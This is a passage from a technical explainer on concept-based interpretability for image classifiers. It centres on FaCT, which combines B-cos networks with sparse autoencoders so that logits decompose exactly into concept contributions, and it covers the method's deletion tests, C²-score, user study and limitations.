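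This evidence covers only one class, one model, one layer and 50 images. The result also weakens with more than one component, because the PRCA heatmap then moves towards the target. The attack's objective was to change the complete heatmap, not the first component specifically, so an attacker who knew about PRCA might add that component to the objective and defeat it too. The errors compare heatmaps, so they do not show whether the scores R_k stay stable under the attack, which fixed only the total relevance.

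### Building the decomposition into the model

All of these problems arise from explaining a network that was not designed to be explained. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier designed so that its logits are sums of concept contributions.

They begin with a B-cos network, which has no biases and replaces the ReLU layer with units of the form

output = (w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

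where w has length 1, cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between weights and input, and B is a constant. If we count the cosine factor as part of the weights, the whole network becomes one matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. FaCT then inserts a sparse autoencoder without biases at one or more layers, with 8,192 or 16,384 features. At each position in the image only a few features stay active, usually 16 or 32. The layers above see only the rebuilt activations.

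A logit is therefore exactly

logit = Σ_k Σ_positions (activation of concept k) · (its weight for this input)

This is the relevance formula for autoencoder features, z_i (d_i · c), with the input-dependent weight replacing d_i · c. It lacks the error term that makes the sum inexact in an ordinary network, because the model never uses what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The concepts' activations can also be traced to pixels without loss.

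The contributions sum exactly to the output, but they do not predict how the output changes when an input is removed. For example, with B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6, the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8, and the second input contributes nothing. Removing that input raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Treating the cosine as a fixed weight is a convention, like AttnLRP's fixed normalisation factor, and an exact sum alone cannot validate it.

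Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested concept contributions by deleting concepts in order of contribution for 400 images from 50 classes and recording how fast the top logit and the accuracy fell. Both fell faster than when the researchers ordered the concepts by gradient or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random deletions. The Sobol estimate was at a disadvantage because, with thousands of concepts, it was feasible to use only 4 of the 32 sampling designs that an earlier method used. The researchers did not compare the contributions with LRP or Integrated Gradients.

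In the earlier layers, deleting a few concepts removed most of the model's accuracy. These concepts were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they encode average activations. The contributions still gave the best deletion order when these concepts were exempt. But a concept that contributes to every decision does little to explain why the model chose "school bus".

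FaCT loses less than 3% in ImageNet accuracy compared with the B-cos network it starts from. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduce the C²-score to measure whether a concept picks out the same thing in different images. They average features from DINOv2, a separately trained vision model, over the pixels in the concept's heatmap and compare the averages between images. The score is defined so that a random heatmap gets zero. On a ResNet-50, the score was 0.09 for the B-cos network's channels and 0.37 for FaCT's concepts.

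The C²-score agrees fairly well with people's judgement. In a user study, all 38 volunteers' rankings of concepts correlated positively with it, and for 20 of them the correlation exceeded 0.7. The volunteers also found FaCT's concepts easier to interpret than channels. Adding heatmaps to the example images raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. However, the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and low scores tend to rise on a second rating anyway. The volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts seemed, and in the CRP border study such ratings had little relation to whether people understood the model.

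FaCT uses the same concepts for all classes, so it can show why the model confuses two classes. In one example, the model mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, and each sport also had one concept that supported it alone. CRAFT, which learns separate concepts for each class, found a "floor" concept for each sport but did not connect the two concepts.

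An exact decomposition does not show which concepts are the right ones. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders at different sparsity levels. These had a stability score of 0.70 to 0.76, so they shared many concepts but not all. The volunteers found some concepts meaningless, and the researchers leave open whether a model could do as well without those concepts.

These drawbacks are modest for someone choosing a new image classifier. Running FaCT on 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds, compared with 104 for the plain B-cos network. But FaCT explains only its own predictions. If a hospital already uses a standard VGG16 that relies on a watermark or a timestamp, a FaCT model trained for the same task might not share that flaw. To find it, someone has to explain the VGG16 itself with relevance scores and their error terms, then check the suspicious concepts by removing them.
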